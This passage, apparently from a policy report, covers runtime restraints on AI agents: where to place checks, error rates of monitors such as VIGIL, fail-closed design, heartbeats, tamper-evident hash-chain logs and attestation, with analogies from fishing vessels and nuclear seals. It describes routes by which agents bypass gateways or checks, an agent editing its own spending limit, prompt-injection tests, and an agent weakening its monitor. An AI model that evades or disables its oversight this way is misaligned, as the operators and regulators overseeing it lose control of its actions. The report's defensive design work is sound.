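| Hardware | Chip maker and owner of the machine | Suppliers, prices and almost everything else about an order |

A check in the model service can read every tool call the model proposes. But the agent software might change the call or send it twice, and the developer would not know. An operator can also avoid the check by switching to another company's model.

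An agent's actions are most fully visible from inside the agent software. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) propose checks at eight points in this software, including document searches, memory access, tool calls and report writing. At each point, the software refuses any request without a valid record of who is asking and what they may do. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent that can write code could in principle bypass checks running inside its own process.

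A gateway runs outside that process. In Racioppi's design, the company's systems accept connections only from the gateway, so the agent has no other way to reach them. But an agent that also had a browser and a company credit card could bypass the gateway and buy from a supplier's public website, which isn't set up this way.

The operating environment covers files, programs and network connections, so it can catch actions that never pass through the gateway. Schneider observed that rules written in an operating system's terms only roughly capture what people want. For example, a firewall can block connections to an unknown server, but it can't distinguish a EUR 500 order from a EUR 8,000 one sent to the same supplier. Hardware is coarser still: it could cut off the network or the power, but it may be more useful for proving which software is running than for judging orders.

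The gateway seems the best place to enforce the purchasing rules, because it handles suppliers and prices and the agent does not control it. The company would still want network controls to close routes that bypass the gateway. Schneider showed that monitors used together enforce all their rules at once, so the two layers would not undermine each other. But a company that rents a finished agent may get its logs and no way to intercept its actions. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such a company can only check the actions afterwards. A duty to keep a restraint active would force it to change supplier or the supplier to open its product to interception.

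Wherever a restraint is placed, it can't stop an order that satisfies every rule but is still a bad idea. Racioppi says that his constraints bound "authority, not judgment". If an agent pays an approved supplier EUR 4,900 for a single office chair and breaks no rule, the restraint has worked as designed.

### Missed stops and false stops

In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a restraint that uses an agent's history. A language model translates written rules into formal ones, and ordinary software then checks the agent's actions against them. The test set held 152 recorded runs by agents on office, operational and engineering tasks, and the agent broke a rule in 72 of them. They also gave the runs to AgentSpec and Progent, two existing systems that check each action as the agent proposes it, and to a language model that read each whole run and gave a verdict.

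| System | Missed stops, of 72 | False stops, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 3 (4%) | 8 (10%) |
| AgentSpec | 38 (53%) | 12 (15%) |
| Progent | 32 (44%) | 47 (59%) |
| Language model as judge | 24 (33%) | 5 (6%) |

The systems that check single actions missed about half the violations, which supports the argument for using history. The size of the gap is less reliable, because Li and colleagues selected and labelled the runs themselves and chose the kind of violation their system was built to catch. They also used AgentDojo, a public collection of tests in which planted text is meant to hijack an agent and a single action is usually enough to reveal the violation. On those tests, VIGIL caught 298 violating runs with 35 false stops, and the language model caught 297 with 34.

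All of Progent's false stops in the 152 runs came from its list of permitted actions, which left out many safe ones. In one of VIGIL's missed stops, the agent ran a script that archived a file and deleted the original without the required check in between. VIGIL detected the start of the script but not the steps inside it. One of VIGIL's false stops came from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The language model dropped the word "bulk" when translating the rule, so VIGIL stopped the agent from moving one meeting.

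*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules, such as requiring approval before any payment or deletion, by replaying AgentDojo recordings of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The rules missed 30% of 1,931 successful attacks and fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29%). AgentDojo gives users no chance to approve anything, so every payment in it looks unapproved. A company whose managers do approve payments should see fewer false stops.

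The same study tested a narrower rule, closer to an approved supplier list, that flagged only payments to payees who had not appeared in the account's earlier records. On banking tasks, this rule reduced false stops from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs but raised missed stops from 21% to 30% of successful attacks. Twenty-five runs is a very small sample, but the narrower rule also removed 75 false stops and added none across 700 harmless banking runs by many models.

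Kekatos and colleagues also ran their general rules on R-Judge, a set of agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The rules caught only 71 of 301 unsafe records and flagged 44 of 270 safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involved things like bad advice or leaked private information, which a check on the type of action can't recognise. One would expect this result from Koch's ranking. By contrast, *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports correct decisions in 20 of 20 scenarios, but its developers designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the score mainly shows that the software follows its rules.

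The VIGIL and Kekatos figures come from recordings, not from blocking a live agent. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) offers some reassurance, because its check made identical decisions on 2,975 tool calls whether it ran after the event or in a simulation before each call. But recordings can't show what an agent does after a refusal. It might give up, find an approved supplier or split the order.

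The test sets also contain far more violations than a normal workplace would. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 purchasing runs break a rule. At VIGIL's error rates, the restraint would catch nine or ten of them, but it would also stop 99 of the 990 harmless runs, so about nine stops in ten would be false. Exact rules about suppliers and prices should produce fewer errors than rules a language model has translated from prose, but a company would need to measure this on its own orders. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new rules without enforcement to see what they would have blocked.

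Some restraints help agents finish their work, which leaves operators little reason to weaken them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small fixed checks on tool calls can raise the share of tasks agents complete, because the checks stop errors that would silently corrupt the database and make a task unrecoverable. Koch cites ToolSafe, which reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average while completion of harmless tasks rose by roughly 10%.

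The automatic part of the check adds little delay. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.198 milliseconds per decision, though on only a handful of test calls, one of which it misjudged. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run, but a language model spent about 4 seconds of that translating the rules, and a company could translate them once and reuse the result. The check itself took 0.27 seconds. A manager's approval might take an hour or a day, so the delay staff notice will depend mostly on how many orders the restraint holds for approval.

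## Keeping the restraint running, and what happens when it fails

A restraint protects the purchasing company only while it is running. Software crashes and networks drop out, so the company needs a way to notice a failure quickly and a rule for what the agent does next. The agent stops in a fail-closed design and carries on in a fail-open one. Failing closed is usually safer for a purchasing agent, but it can also block legitimate use. In March 2026, a cyberattack on the interlock vendor Intoxalock left sober drivers unable to start their cars, because interlocks fail closed when the driver can't get them serviced.

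### Noticing that the restraint has stopped

The usual way to detect a failed restraint is a heartbeat, a short signal that the restraint sends at regular intervals, say every 10 seconds. A program separate from the agent should receive the signal, because the agent could ignore a missing one. The company also sets a timeout, which is how long the receiver waits for a signal before it treats the restraint as failed.

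The part of the restraint that sends the heartbeat may keep working after the part that checks orders has crashed, so a heartbeat doesn't prove that orders are being checked. The restraint could therefore test itself on a dummy order to a banned supplier before each heartbeat, and send the heartbeat only if it blocked the order.

A watchdog is a separate component that acts when something goes wrong. The simplest is a timer that cuts the agent off unless the restraint keeps resetting it. The chip maker NVIDIA has a more elaborate version, Sentry, which also monitors the agent's activity. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Sentry runs on separate hardware, which in one NVIDIA design sits between the agent and its AI model. Cutting that connection would leave the agent unable to decide what to do next. NVIDIA claims that Sentry can stop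 an agent within milliseconds, but it works only on supported hardware.

The company can also give the agent a login that expires after five minutes unless the restraint renews it. If the restraint fails or the network goes down, the login expires without anyone having to notice. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes HashiCorp Vault, a product that can issue such short-lived credentials. Revoking a permission is less dependable. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that a ServiceNow product lets businesses revoke an agent's access within seconds, but the instruction to revoke has to arrive, and the permission may stay valid if the network is down.

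### What the agent should do next

When the signal stops, the agent could carry on, slow down, finish its current task or stop at once. The best choice depends on the job. The table compares the purchasing agent with an agent that controls the ventilation in a hospital's operating theatres.

| Response | Purchasing agent | Hospital ventilation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Orders may go out unchecked | Air keeps flowing, but nothing blocks a dangerous setting |
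| Slow down | Fewer orders go out unchecked | The agent may react too late when conditions change |
| Finish the current task | The agent completes the order it has begun and starts no more | The task has no natural end |
| Stop | Staff wait, or order by hand | Air may stay at the wrong setting unless something else takes over |

Stopping the purchasing agent does little harm. A laptop arrives a day late, or an employee places the order by phone. The one complication arises when the agent has paid for an order but not yet recorded the payment. It may then be better to let the agent complete the record, provided that the rule defines a task narrowly. NVIDIA (2026) notes that agents can work for hours on complex tasks, and an agent allowed to finish one of those could be unsupervised for that long.

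Slowing an agent down suits jobs where a sudden stop is dangerous but normal operation is too risky. For roughly the same reason, some diesel engines are designed to lose power after an emissions fault. The purchasing agent might drop to one small order an hour. Each order could still be wrong, so slowing down limits the damage without preventing it.

The hospital can't switch its agent off unless something else can take over, because patients still need air. The replacement could be a basic controller that holds a fixed airflow, or an engineer who works the system by hand. With either in place, stopping the agent is fairly safe. The same is true of an agent that adjusts the output of a power station. A regulator could reasonably require a tested fallback before an agent is allowed to control such equipment, and require the agent to hand over control when its restraint fails.

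People may also cause the failure on purpose. Anyone who cuts the signal gets an unrestrained agent if the agent is designed to carry on, or disrupts the company if it is designed to stop. A few hours without purchasing usually does less harm than an unrestrained agent would, but that may not be true of a few minutes without ventilation.

### What OpenShell does when a connection drops

NVIDIA's OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. A supervisor checks the agent's outgoing requests against a policy. A central gateway supplies the policies and manages many sandboxes.

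When OpenShell's supervisor loses its connection to the gateway and can't refresh its settings, it keeps the last ones that worked, according to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*. NVIDIA doesn't describe freezing the agent in this case. The agent and the checks on it keep running, but the rules may be out of date. If a purchasing company's connection failed at nine o'clock and the company removed a fraudulent supplier from its list at ten, the supervisor would go on approving orders to that supplier.

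A failure of the supervisor itself would be more serious. According to NVIDIA, the agent's network access passes through the supervisor, which also keeps the real passwords and keys outside the agent's sandbox. The agent would therefore probably lose access to outside systems, though it might still be able to work on files within the sandbox. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* records that version 0.1.6, released on 27 October 2026, added a way to suspend and resume a sandbox. An operator could presumably connect this to a heartbeat signal, so that the whole sandbox is suspended if the signal stops.

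The design has also changed. *How OpenShell Works* describes the supervisor as running inside every sandbox, but in October NVIDIA described it as running completely separately from the sandbox. Separation should make the supervisor harder for an agent to interfere with, but it may also add a connection that can break. A law requiring an agent to stop whenever its restraint "disconnects" would have to specify which connection it covers.

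### How many missed beats to allow

A heartbeat can get lost even when the restraint is working. Suppose the restraint sends one every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day, and each has a 0.1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. If the agent stops after a single missed heartbeat, it will stop needlessly about 8,640 × 0.001 = 8.6 times a day, and staff would soon look for a way to switch the heartbeat off.

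The company can instead wait for several missed beats in a row before stopping the agent. The chance of losing three particular beats in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion, so the agent would stop falsely about 0.0000086 times a day, or once in roughly 317 years. However, when the restraint really has failed, the agent runs unsupervised for longer.

| Missed beats before the agent stops | False stops per agent | Longest unsupervised period | Actions in that period, at two a second |
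|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 a day | 10 seconds | 20 |
| 2 | One in about 116 days | 20 seconds | 40 |
| 3 | One in about 317 years | 30 seconds | 60 |

On these figures, two missed beats might be enough for a company with one agent. At that setting, a company with 1,000 agents would get 8.6 false stops a day across its fleet, so it would probably prefer to wait for three missed beats.

Whether the agent can do harm in those 30 seconds depends on where the restraint sits. If it monitors actions without having to approve them, all 60 go ahead unchecked. If it is a gateway that every order must pass through, a crash stops all orders, and the heartbeat mainly helps staff see why purchasing has stopped. The unsupervised period still matters for any action that doesn't go through the gateway.

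The figure of 317 years also depends on losses being independent, which they rarely are. A beat is often lost because the network is overloaded or a server is restarting, so the next beat is likely to be lost too. Suppose the average loss stays at 0.1%, but after each lost beat the chance of losing the next is 50%. The agent would then lose three or more in a row about once a day.

A shared outage is worse, because it affects every agent at the same time. If 1,000 agents depend on one server and it goes down for a minute, all of them stop within about half a minute of each other. A faulty update can cause a shared outage across many companies, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Letting agents miss more beats before they stop is not a safe way to handle a long outage. Intoxalock's systems were down for eight days, or about 69,000 missed beats at one every 10 seconds, and an agent set to tolerate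 that many would be unsupervised for more than a week.

### The Intoxalock outage

An interlock eventually prevents the car from starting if the driver misses a calibration appointment. CT Mirror reports that some Connecticut drivers need a calibration every 25 to 30 days. Intoxalock's service centres could not calibrate a device without a connection to the company's servers.

Intoxalock paused some of its systems as a precaution after a cyberattack on 14 March 2026, but the breath testers in people's cars kept working. The company's spokesperson told Landes, in *Cyberattack on Vehicle Breathalyzer System Leaves Drivers Stranded Across the U.S*, that the outage affected drivers whose calibration was due from that day on, and drivers who needed a calibration to unlock their device after, for instance, a failed breath test. Cars accumulated at service centres. Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock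 Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* describes a repair shop in Maine whose car park was full for at least a week.

Intoxalock (2026) kept a dated log of its response. It announced a "cybersecurity event" on 15 March, and on 17 March it told customers to keep using their devices as normal. Service centres could not give drivers a 10-day extension until 18 March. To offer it, the company had to build new software for its calibration equipment and coordinate with state regulators. Full service resumed on the evening of 22 March.

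Landes lists Arkansas, Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington as excluded from the extension, while a later notice from Intoxalock names only Michigan and Washington. Tennessee drivers who missed the 24 March deadline to return risked a longer term on the interlock or having to restart the programme.

Several news reports exaggerated the number of stranded drivers. Mugglehead's *Iowa breathalyzer company gets systems back online after 8-day cyberattack outage* (2026) says that roughly 150,000 drivers were unable to start their cars, but that is the total number of drivers Intoxalock serves, across 46 states. Even that total is a little uncertain, because Slashdot's *Cyberattack on a Car Breathalyzer Firm Leaves Drivers Stuck* (2026), quoting Wired, gives it as the number of daily users, while Landes gives it as the number of annual users. The company said that the outage did not affect most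 of its customers, but did not say how many were affected.

The best evidence of how many drivers were locked out comes from Connecticut. Intoxalock told reporters there on 21 March that it had about 6,000 customers in the state and that 7–10% of them, or 420 to 600 people, would have needed a calibration since the attack. The same share of all 150,000 drivers would be 10,500 to 15,000. That share looks low, since about a quarter of drivers would have been due that week if everyone needed a calibration every 25 to 30 days. But Landes gives a range of 30 to 120 days, so many drivers may have longer intervals. Some drivers who were due also got the extension in time and were not locked out. The number locked out was probably in the thousands or low tens of thousands.

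Intoxalock promised to cover costs directly caused by the outage, including towing. It would not pay for the calibration at the end of an extension because, it said, the driver would have needed one anyway. Drivers also missed work, but the company didn't mention lost wages in its notices.

*Litigation grows against Iowa maker of ignition locks* (Kauffman, 2026) reports that drivers filed five federal lawsuits in March, which the court has since combined, and a sixth in late July. The drivers accuse the company of negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, and say it failed to take reasonable precautions such as encryption and software updates. One of them, Derrick Curry of Illinois, says he paid more than $700 for a tow, missed a day's work, lost his job the next day and then paid another $300 to have the car towed to a shop that could remove the device. He also says his car shut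 off while he was driving, which would be a different and more dangerous malfunction than a missed calibration.

No court has tested these claims. Intoxalock had not formally answered them when a judge paused the combined case until 1 February 2027 so that the company could finish investigating the attack. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimate that the outage affected "tens of thousands" of users, but they were seeking class-action status, which gives them a reason to prefer a high number. Intoxalock says it is open to discussing a settlement, but that talks won't be useful until it knows how many people were affected. More than four months after the outage, it still had not published a count of its false stops.

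Nakul Goenka, a risk officer at ColorTokens quoted in Security Boulevard, calls the outage a "classic example" of a central control point becoming a single point of failure. Intoxalock's interlocks could run a breath test without the internet, but the weak point was a maintenance step that most drivers would never have thought of as part of the restraint. A purchasing agent's restraint could have similar hidden dependencies, such as a licence check or a list of approved suppliers stored on the vendor's server.

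### What a regulator would have to write down

Intoxalock and the states had to improvise much of their response, but a regulator drafting a duty for AI agents could plan most of such a response in advance.

The first decision is how long an agent may keep working after its restraint fails, known as the grace period. It should vary by agent and task, because an agent can do far more harm by sending payments than by reading catalogues. The purchasing agent could have a few minutes' grace for searching and none for ordering. For a hospital agent, the grace period should be long enough for the fallback to take over.

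An agent need not stop when the vendor's server is down if its restraint keeps a local copy of the rules and goes on checking orders, much as OpenShell's supervisor does. The law would need to limit how old those rules may get. A day-old supplier list is probably fine, but a month-old one isn't. Spending limits are harder to enforce offline, because a restraint that is cut off has no record of what the company's other agents are buying. If four agents share a limit of EUR 40,000, the company could let each spend up to EUR 10,000 while offline. That keeps the total within the limit, but it would sometimes stop an agent that needed more than its share even though the others had money left.

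A long outage may call for a backup supplier. During the Intoxalock outage, people waiting for an installation received instructions for moving to another provider, but drivers with a locked device already in the car could not switch so easily. A company with a purchasing agent could keep a second restraint ready, but it would help only if it didn't share the first one's servers, software or updates. Two restraints that each fail 1% of the time, independently, are both down 0.01% of the time, but if they depend on the same cloud service, both fail whenever it does. A small company may sensibly decide that ordering by hand for a week would cost less than a second restraint, and the law could let it go without one where stopping the agent is safe.

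Some emergencies will still require a person to override the restraint. Intoxalock's 10-day extension was in effect an override. It was a fairly good one because it applied to one requirement, left the breath test in place and ended on a fixed date. An override for an AI agent could work the same way. If a factory urgently needs a part from a supplier that isn't on the approved list, a manager could permit that one order without suspending the spending limit. The agent should never be able to grant itself an override. When there is time, a company might require two people to agree, but a nurse or a control-room engineer must be able to act at once and explain afterwards.

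Software can also limit what an override allows. A component of OpenShell checks whether a proposed set of permissions stays within fixed limits set by the organisation. Biometric Update describes an NVIDIA test of OpenShell in which agents spent about nine hours, over twelve sessions, trying to get permission to change a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on their proposals and wrongly approved one. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. This was a small test by the vendor, but it supports setting a fixed limit on what an approver can allow, whether the approver is a person or another AI system.

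The law should require a record of each override, showing who authorised it, when and why, which rule it suspended, what the agent did in the meantime and when normal checking resumed. Neither the agent nor the person who authorised the override should be able to edit the record. Frequent overrides of the same rule would suggest that the rule is poorly designed, for example because it relies on a supplier list that is always out of date. The record also protects honest staff, because without it a manager who suspended a check to keep a hospital running would be hard to tell from one who did so to hide a purchase.

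## Detecting tampering and telling it from a fault

A missing heartbeat shows that a restraint has stopped but not why. A server may have crashed, or a manager may have switched the restraint off to get an urgent order through. Under the proposed duty, the company would have to report the manager's action to an outside body, while a crash would mainly raise the question of who pays. Someone has to work out which happened, often using records controlled by the people under suspicion.

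### Preventing, resisting and recording

A company can prevent some tampering. If the purchasing agent's login lacks permission to change the restraint's settings, the agent can't use that login to raise its own spending limit. Some managers need that permission, so the company can only make tampering harder for them, for instance by requiring a second manager to approve each change. Two managers could still agree to cheat, so the company also needs records that reveal interference, which make the restraint tamper-evident.

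Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, make a similar distinction for physical devices, which they tested at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. A lock delays an intruder. A seal only records that someone got in, and it is useless until a person inspects it. A burglar alarm reports the entry at once. A seal can still be the sensible choice. The laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) gives the example of a 79-cent bottle of aspirin, which nobody would secure with a hardened lock. A restraint's log works like a seal, and its heartbeat is more like a burglar alarm.

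The duty would cover attempts as well as successes, so the company would also have to record the tampering it prevents. If an agent tries to edit its spending limit and the software blocks the change, the restraint is undamaged, and many companies would discard the record as a routine permission error. But the blocked request is good evidence of an attempt, because a crash or network failure would hardly ever produce a request to change a spending limit. A single blocked request proves little about the agent's intent, though, because an agent exploring unfamiliar software might make one by accident.

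### What might reveal each tamperer

The October 2026 incident at OpenAI showed that an agent can weaken the system that monitors it. In *How Contracts Can Address Agentic AI Monitoring Risk*, Parker and McKinney (2026) ask what a vendor's promise of continuous monitoring means if the agent can interfere with the monitoring. The promise means little unless some of the evidence comes from a system the agent can't reach. Guarding against the other four possible tamperers likewise requires some evidence from a system they can't reach.

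| Tamperer | Signals that could reveal the attempt | Who controls the signals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Refused requests to change the restraint; orders with no matching approval | Vendor or cloud host; operator and suppliers |
| Operator | A new login to the ordering system; payments for orders the restraint never checked | Operator; its bank and suppliers |
| User | Several orders just under the limit, from one person, for similar goods | Operator |
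| Outside attacker | A change to the approved list from an unfamiliar device or at an odd hour | Operator or cloud host |
| Vendor | New code with no announced update; a banned test order that starts to get through | Vendor; whoever sends the test order |

The operator controls many of these signals. This is reasonable when the operator is the victim, since a company wants to catch an employee who splits orders or an attacker who adds a sham supplier. When the operator is the tamperer, its bank and suppliers have the most useful evidence, which is their own records of what the company bought. They would not normally hand these records over on request, so the outside body would need a legal power to obtain them.

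A vendor that loosens its own restraint is hard to catch for a different reason: the vendor writes both the update notes and the software that produces the log. The operator should therefore make up its own test orders and vary them rather than rely on the restraint's dummy-order test, because a vendor that knew the test in advance could build software that recognises it.

### A log that reveals changes

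Anyone with the right permissions can edit an ordinary log file. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) lists the lack of signed action logs and tamper-evident audit trails among the gaps in current AI governance. The usual remedy is a hash chain. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code. The same record always gives the same code, and the slightest change gives a different one. With a good function, nobody can in practice find another record with the same code.

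In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on the entry before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, record i is the text of entry i, and h(i−1) is the code of the previous entry. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h(0). Suppose a manager raises the agent's spending limit, lets a large order through and later rewrites the log to hide the change. The codes in this example are invented, and real ones are much longer.

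| Entry | Original record | Original code | Record after the rewrite | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order for EUR 3,000 permitted | 7c1 | Unchanged | 7c1 |
| 2 | Limit raised from EUR 5,000 to EUR 50,000 | b94 | Supplier's phone number updated | 2e8 |
| 3 | Order for EUR 40,000 permitted | 05f | Unchanged | d36 |

If the manager changes only the text of entry 2, an auditor who recalculates its code will get 2e8, while the log still contains b94. If the manager also replaces b94 with 2e8, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because its stored code is 05f and the auditor's calculation, which starts from 2e8, gives d36. Altering one entry therefore breaks the chain from that point on.

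A manager who controls the whole log can get round this by recalculating every later code. The log then contains 7c1, 2e8 and d36, which form a valid chain even though the history is false. The auditor can detect the fraud only by knowing that the last code used to be 05f, so the company has to store the latest code outside its control soon after each entry. If the outside body received 05f at half past nine, a log rewritten after that will not match. The code reveals almost nothing about the orders, so the company can send it without disclosing its business.

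Racioppi proposes to have an accredited outside service timestamp the codes for batches of entries. EU law would then presume that the timestamped record is intact, so a party that disputed it would have to show otherwise. But a timestamp proves only that a code existed at a certain time. An operator that kept the timestamps itself could keep two versions of the log, have both timestamped and later produce whichever suited it. Lodging one code per period with the outside body prevents this, because the operator has to commit to one version before any dispute arises.

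An operator that lodges a code once an hour has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries. Lodging every minute would cut this to a minute but would take 1,440 codes a day for each agent. A company with many agents can combine their latest codes into one, so the number lodged need not grow with the number of agents. Racioppi admits that an operator could still suppress records before lodging them, and suggests shorter intervals or a second party's signature.

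Even a valid chain with properly lodged codes doesn't prove the log is complete. Orders placed through a second login leave no entry, and the chain shows no gap because each entry is linked to whatever entry came before it. Racioppi says an auditor could verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this depends on every action passing through his gateway, and the hashes can't establish that. He plans to test completeness by crashing parts of the system and checking whether every call that reached a tool has a log entry, but he has not yet reported results.

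The best way to check that the restraint's log is complete is to compare it with a count from the system the agent acts on. If the ordering system received 412 orders in a week and the log contains 410 approvals, two orders bypassed the restraint or the log lost two entries. The operator could also falsify the ordering system's records, but falsifying the suppliers' invoices for those orders would be harder.

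### Checking which code is running

A vendor or operator might leave the log unchanged and replace the restraint with a weaker program. Attestation can detect this. Suppose an inspector has tested version 4.2 of the restraint, and the outside body wants to know whether the purchasing company is running it.

When the company's machine loads the restraint, a protected component, often a security chip, computes a hash of the program. Engineers call this hash the measurement. The outside body then sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs the measurement and the number together with a secret key that is meant never to leave the chip. The outside body checks the signature with a matching public key, which the chip's maker vouches for, and compares the measurement with the known measurement for version 4.2. The random number prevents the company from resending an old answer.

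If the measurement doesn't match, the company is running different software, but that may be an innocent security update. The vendor would have to register each new version before releasing it, or every update would look like tampering.

A matching measurement identifies the code but doesn't show whether its rules are any good. Unless the chip also measures the settings, version 4.2 gives the same measurement with a spending limit of EUR 5 million as with a limit of EUR 5,000. If the chip does measure them, the measurement changes every time the company adds a supplier. The chip also typically measures the program when it loads, so the measurement may not reflect later changes in memory. Nor can the measurement show that every order goes through the restraint.

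*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a failure that involved no tampering and that attestation of this kind would probably not have caught. A Vietnamese bank was trying out an agent that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a misconfigured rule for converting names to plain Latin letters dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The paper proposes a certificate that ties a particular version of an agent to its test results, so that someone who finds a matching measurement would have some evidence of how that version behaves. But the generated tests covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements in the pilot, so even a certified version could have many untested faults.

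Attestation is also weaker when the operator owns the machine, because an operator with months of private access to the chip can try to extract its key or interfere with the hardware around it. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, warn that computer systems are often highly vulnerable to physical tampering. Running the restraint on a cloud company's hardware keeps the operator away from the chip, but the outside body then has to trust the cloud company, which may also be the vendor.

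### Fishing vessels that go silent

Fisheries researchers have had to distinguish deliberate silence from technical failure on a large scale. Many fishing vessels carry a transponder that broadcasts their position, originally to prevent collisions. Authorities and campaigners use satellite records of these broadcasts to look for illegal fishing. A crew can switch the transponder off for privacy, but Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems transmissions*, point out that gaps in the broadcasts also occur when too many ships transmit in one place or when the ship's equipment or the receiver performs badly.

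Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to identify deliberate gaps in more than 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. They excluded waters within 50 nautical miles of shore, where signals interfere with each other, and areas where satellites normally received ten or fewer positions per vessel a day. They also excluded gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies too much over such periods. They then checked how often satellites had picked up the vessel in the 12 hours before it disappeared, since poor reception is a less likely explanation when the signal had been coming through clearly.

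This left 55,368 suspected cases of deliberate disabling, which hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea, depending on how one counts the longest gaps. More than 40% of the vessels in these waters had at least one suspected case.

On a labelled test set, 86% of the gaps that the method flagged were deliberate, and it wrongly flagged 3.72% of the innocent ones. If the 86% held for the full data, roughly 7,750 of the 55,368 flagged cases would be false accusations. Welch and colleagues chose to limit false positives, so the method also missed many deliberate gaps. They give it a combined score of 0.739 on a scale that rewards correct accusations more than finding every case. Together with the 86%, this score implies that the method found only about 47% of the deliberate gaps in the test set.

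The results would look worse where deliberate disabling is rarer. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* reports that technical problems such as low satellite coverage caused most of the unseen activity there, and that deliberate disabling caused 11 to 16%. Suppose an outside body received reports of 1,000 lost restraints, 130 of them caused deliberately. With Welch and colleagues' error rates, it would correctly flag about 61 of the 130 and wrongly flag about 32 of the other 870. About a third of its accusations would be false, and it would miss more than half the tampering. Nobody knows what proportion of lost restraints on AI agents would be deliberate, so these figures only illustrate how much the results depend on that proportion.

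A person who knew the filters could also exploit them, by going silent for eleven hours at a time or only in areas with bad reception. An operator could wait for a real network failure before switching off an agent's restraint. A 12-hour minimum would be useless for agents, since an agent taking two actions a second would complete 86,400 in that time.

A confirmed case of deliberate disabling may also be innocent. Welch and colleagues found signs that tuna vessels switch off their transponders to hide from pirates, and that trawlers do so to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. The rules on when a vessel must transmit vary so much that the researchers could not tell which disabling events were illegal. Some accompanied illegal fishing. The *Oyang 77* stopped transmitting nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it fishing inside them.

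American trawlers off Alaska also go silent often, but they carry a second tracker that the authorities can read and competitors can't, and that crews may not legally turn off. An operator that worries about exposing its purchasing to rivals could similarly be offered a signal that goes only to the outside body. Another vessel switched off its main transponder but left one running on its fishing gear, which revealed a transfer of catch to a cargo ship that both vessels had permission to make. For an AI agent, the ordering system could serve as the second tracker. If the restraint is silent but orders from the agent keep arriving, the network is evidently working and something else caused the silence. If all the agents on one server go quiet together and no orders arrive, a fault is much more likely.

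### Seals and cameras at nuclear sites

Nuclear inspectors have to leave equipment with the party they are inspecting. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, verified 26,000 seals in 2023 and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. Some of the seals protect the agency's own equipment. If an inspector finds a broken seal, camera footage may show whether a worker knocked it or someone opened the container. An AI agent's restraint likewise needs a second record, kept separately, that can show what caused a break in the first.

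Seals have done badly in published tests. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, tried 289 attacks on 198 kinds of seal and defeated every kind quickly with simple methods. Defeating a seal means opening it and then resealing or replacing it without the inspector noticing. By 2006, the Los Alamos team had studied 244 kinds in detail. The fastest attack on each took one practised person a median of 43 seconds, with tools and supplies costing $5. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the attack. About 19% of these seals had a role in nuclear safeguards, according to Johnston (2006), in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*.

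The evidence for most of these defeats is limited. The team proved only 7% of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with the people who use or inspect the seals. For 34%, it had nobody to test against and relied on its own judgement. In most other cases, the users saw the attack or heard it described and agreed that it would work. On the other hand, Johnston and Garcia say that inspectors in such tests are unusually alert and that managers tend to send their best ones, so ordinary inspections may catch less. The tests are about twenty years old and covered seals alone, so they can't show how often someone would defeat a seal under camera surveillance today.

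The team thought 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, which more often involved changing how people install and inspect the seals than changing the seals themselves. Johnston and colleagues found that users almost never made such changes. Rules for a restraint's log would likewise have to cover both its design and its inspection.

Los Alamos National Laboratory also describes "anti-evidence" seals, which store a secret from the start and erase it the moment they detect an intrusion. An ordinary seal has to store the evidence that someone opened it until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to erase the evidence or fit a fresh seal. With an anti-evidence seal, the intruder has no evidence to erase and can't restore a secret he doesn't know. The inspector also has to report the secret, which proves that he checked the seal. The inventors rate the security of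 their own prototypes as medium to high or high, and don't report an independent test.

An agent's restraint could hold a secret key, sign each heartbeat with it and erase it on detecting interference. Someone who tampered with the restraint and then restarted it could not produce valid heartbeats. However, software may not detect the interference in time to erase the key. An ordinary fault might also erase it, so a lost key would show that something had happened, but not that anyone was to blame.

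### Classifying an event

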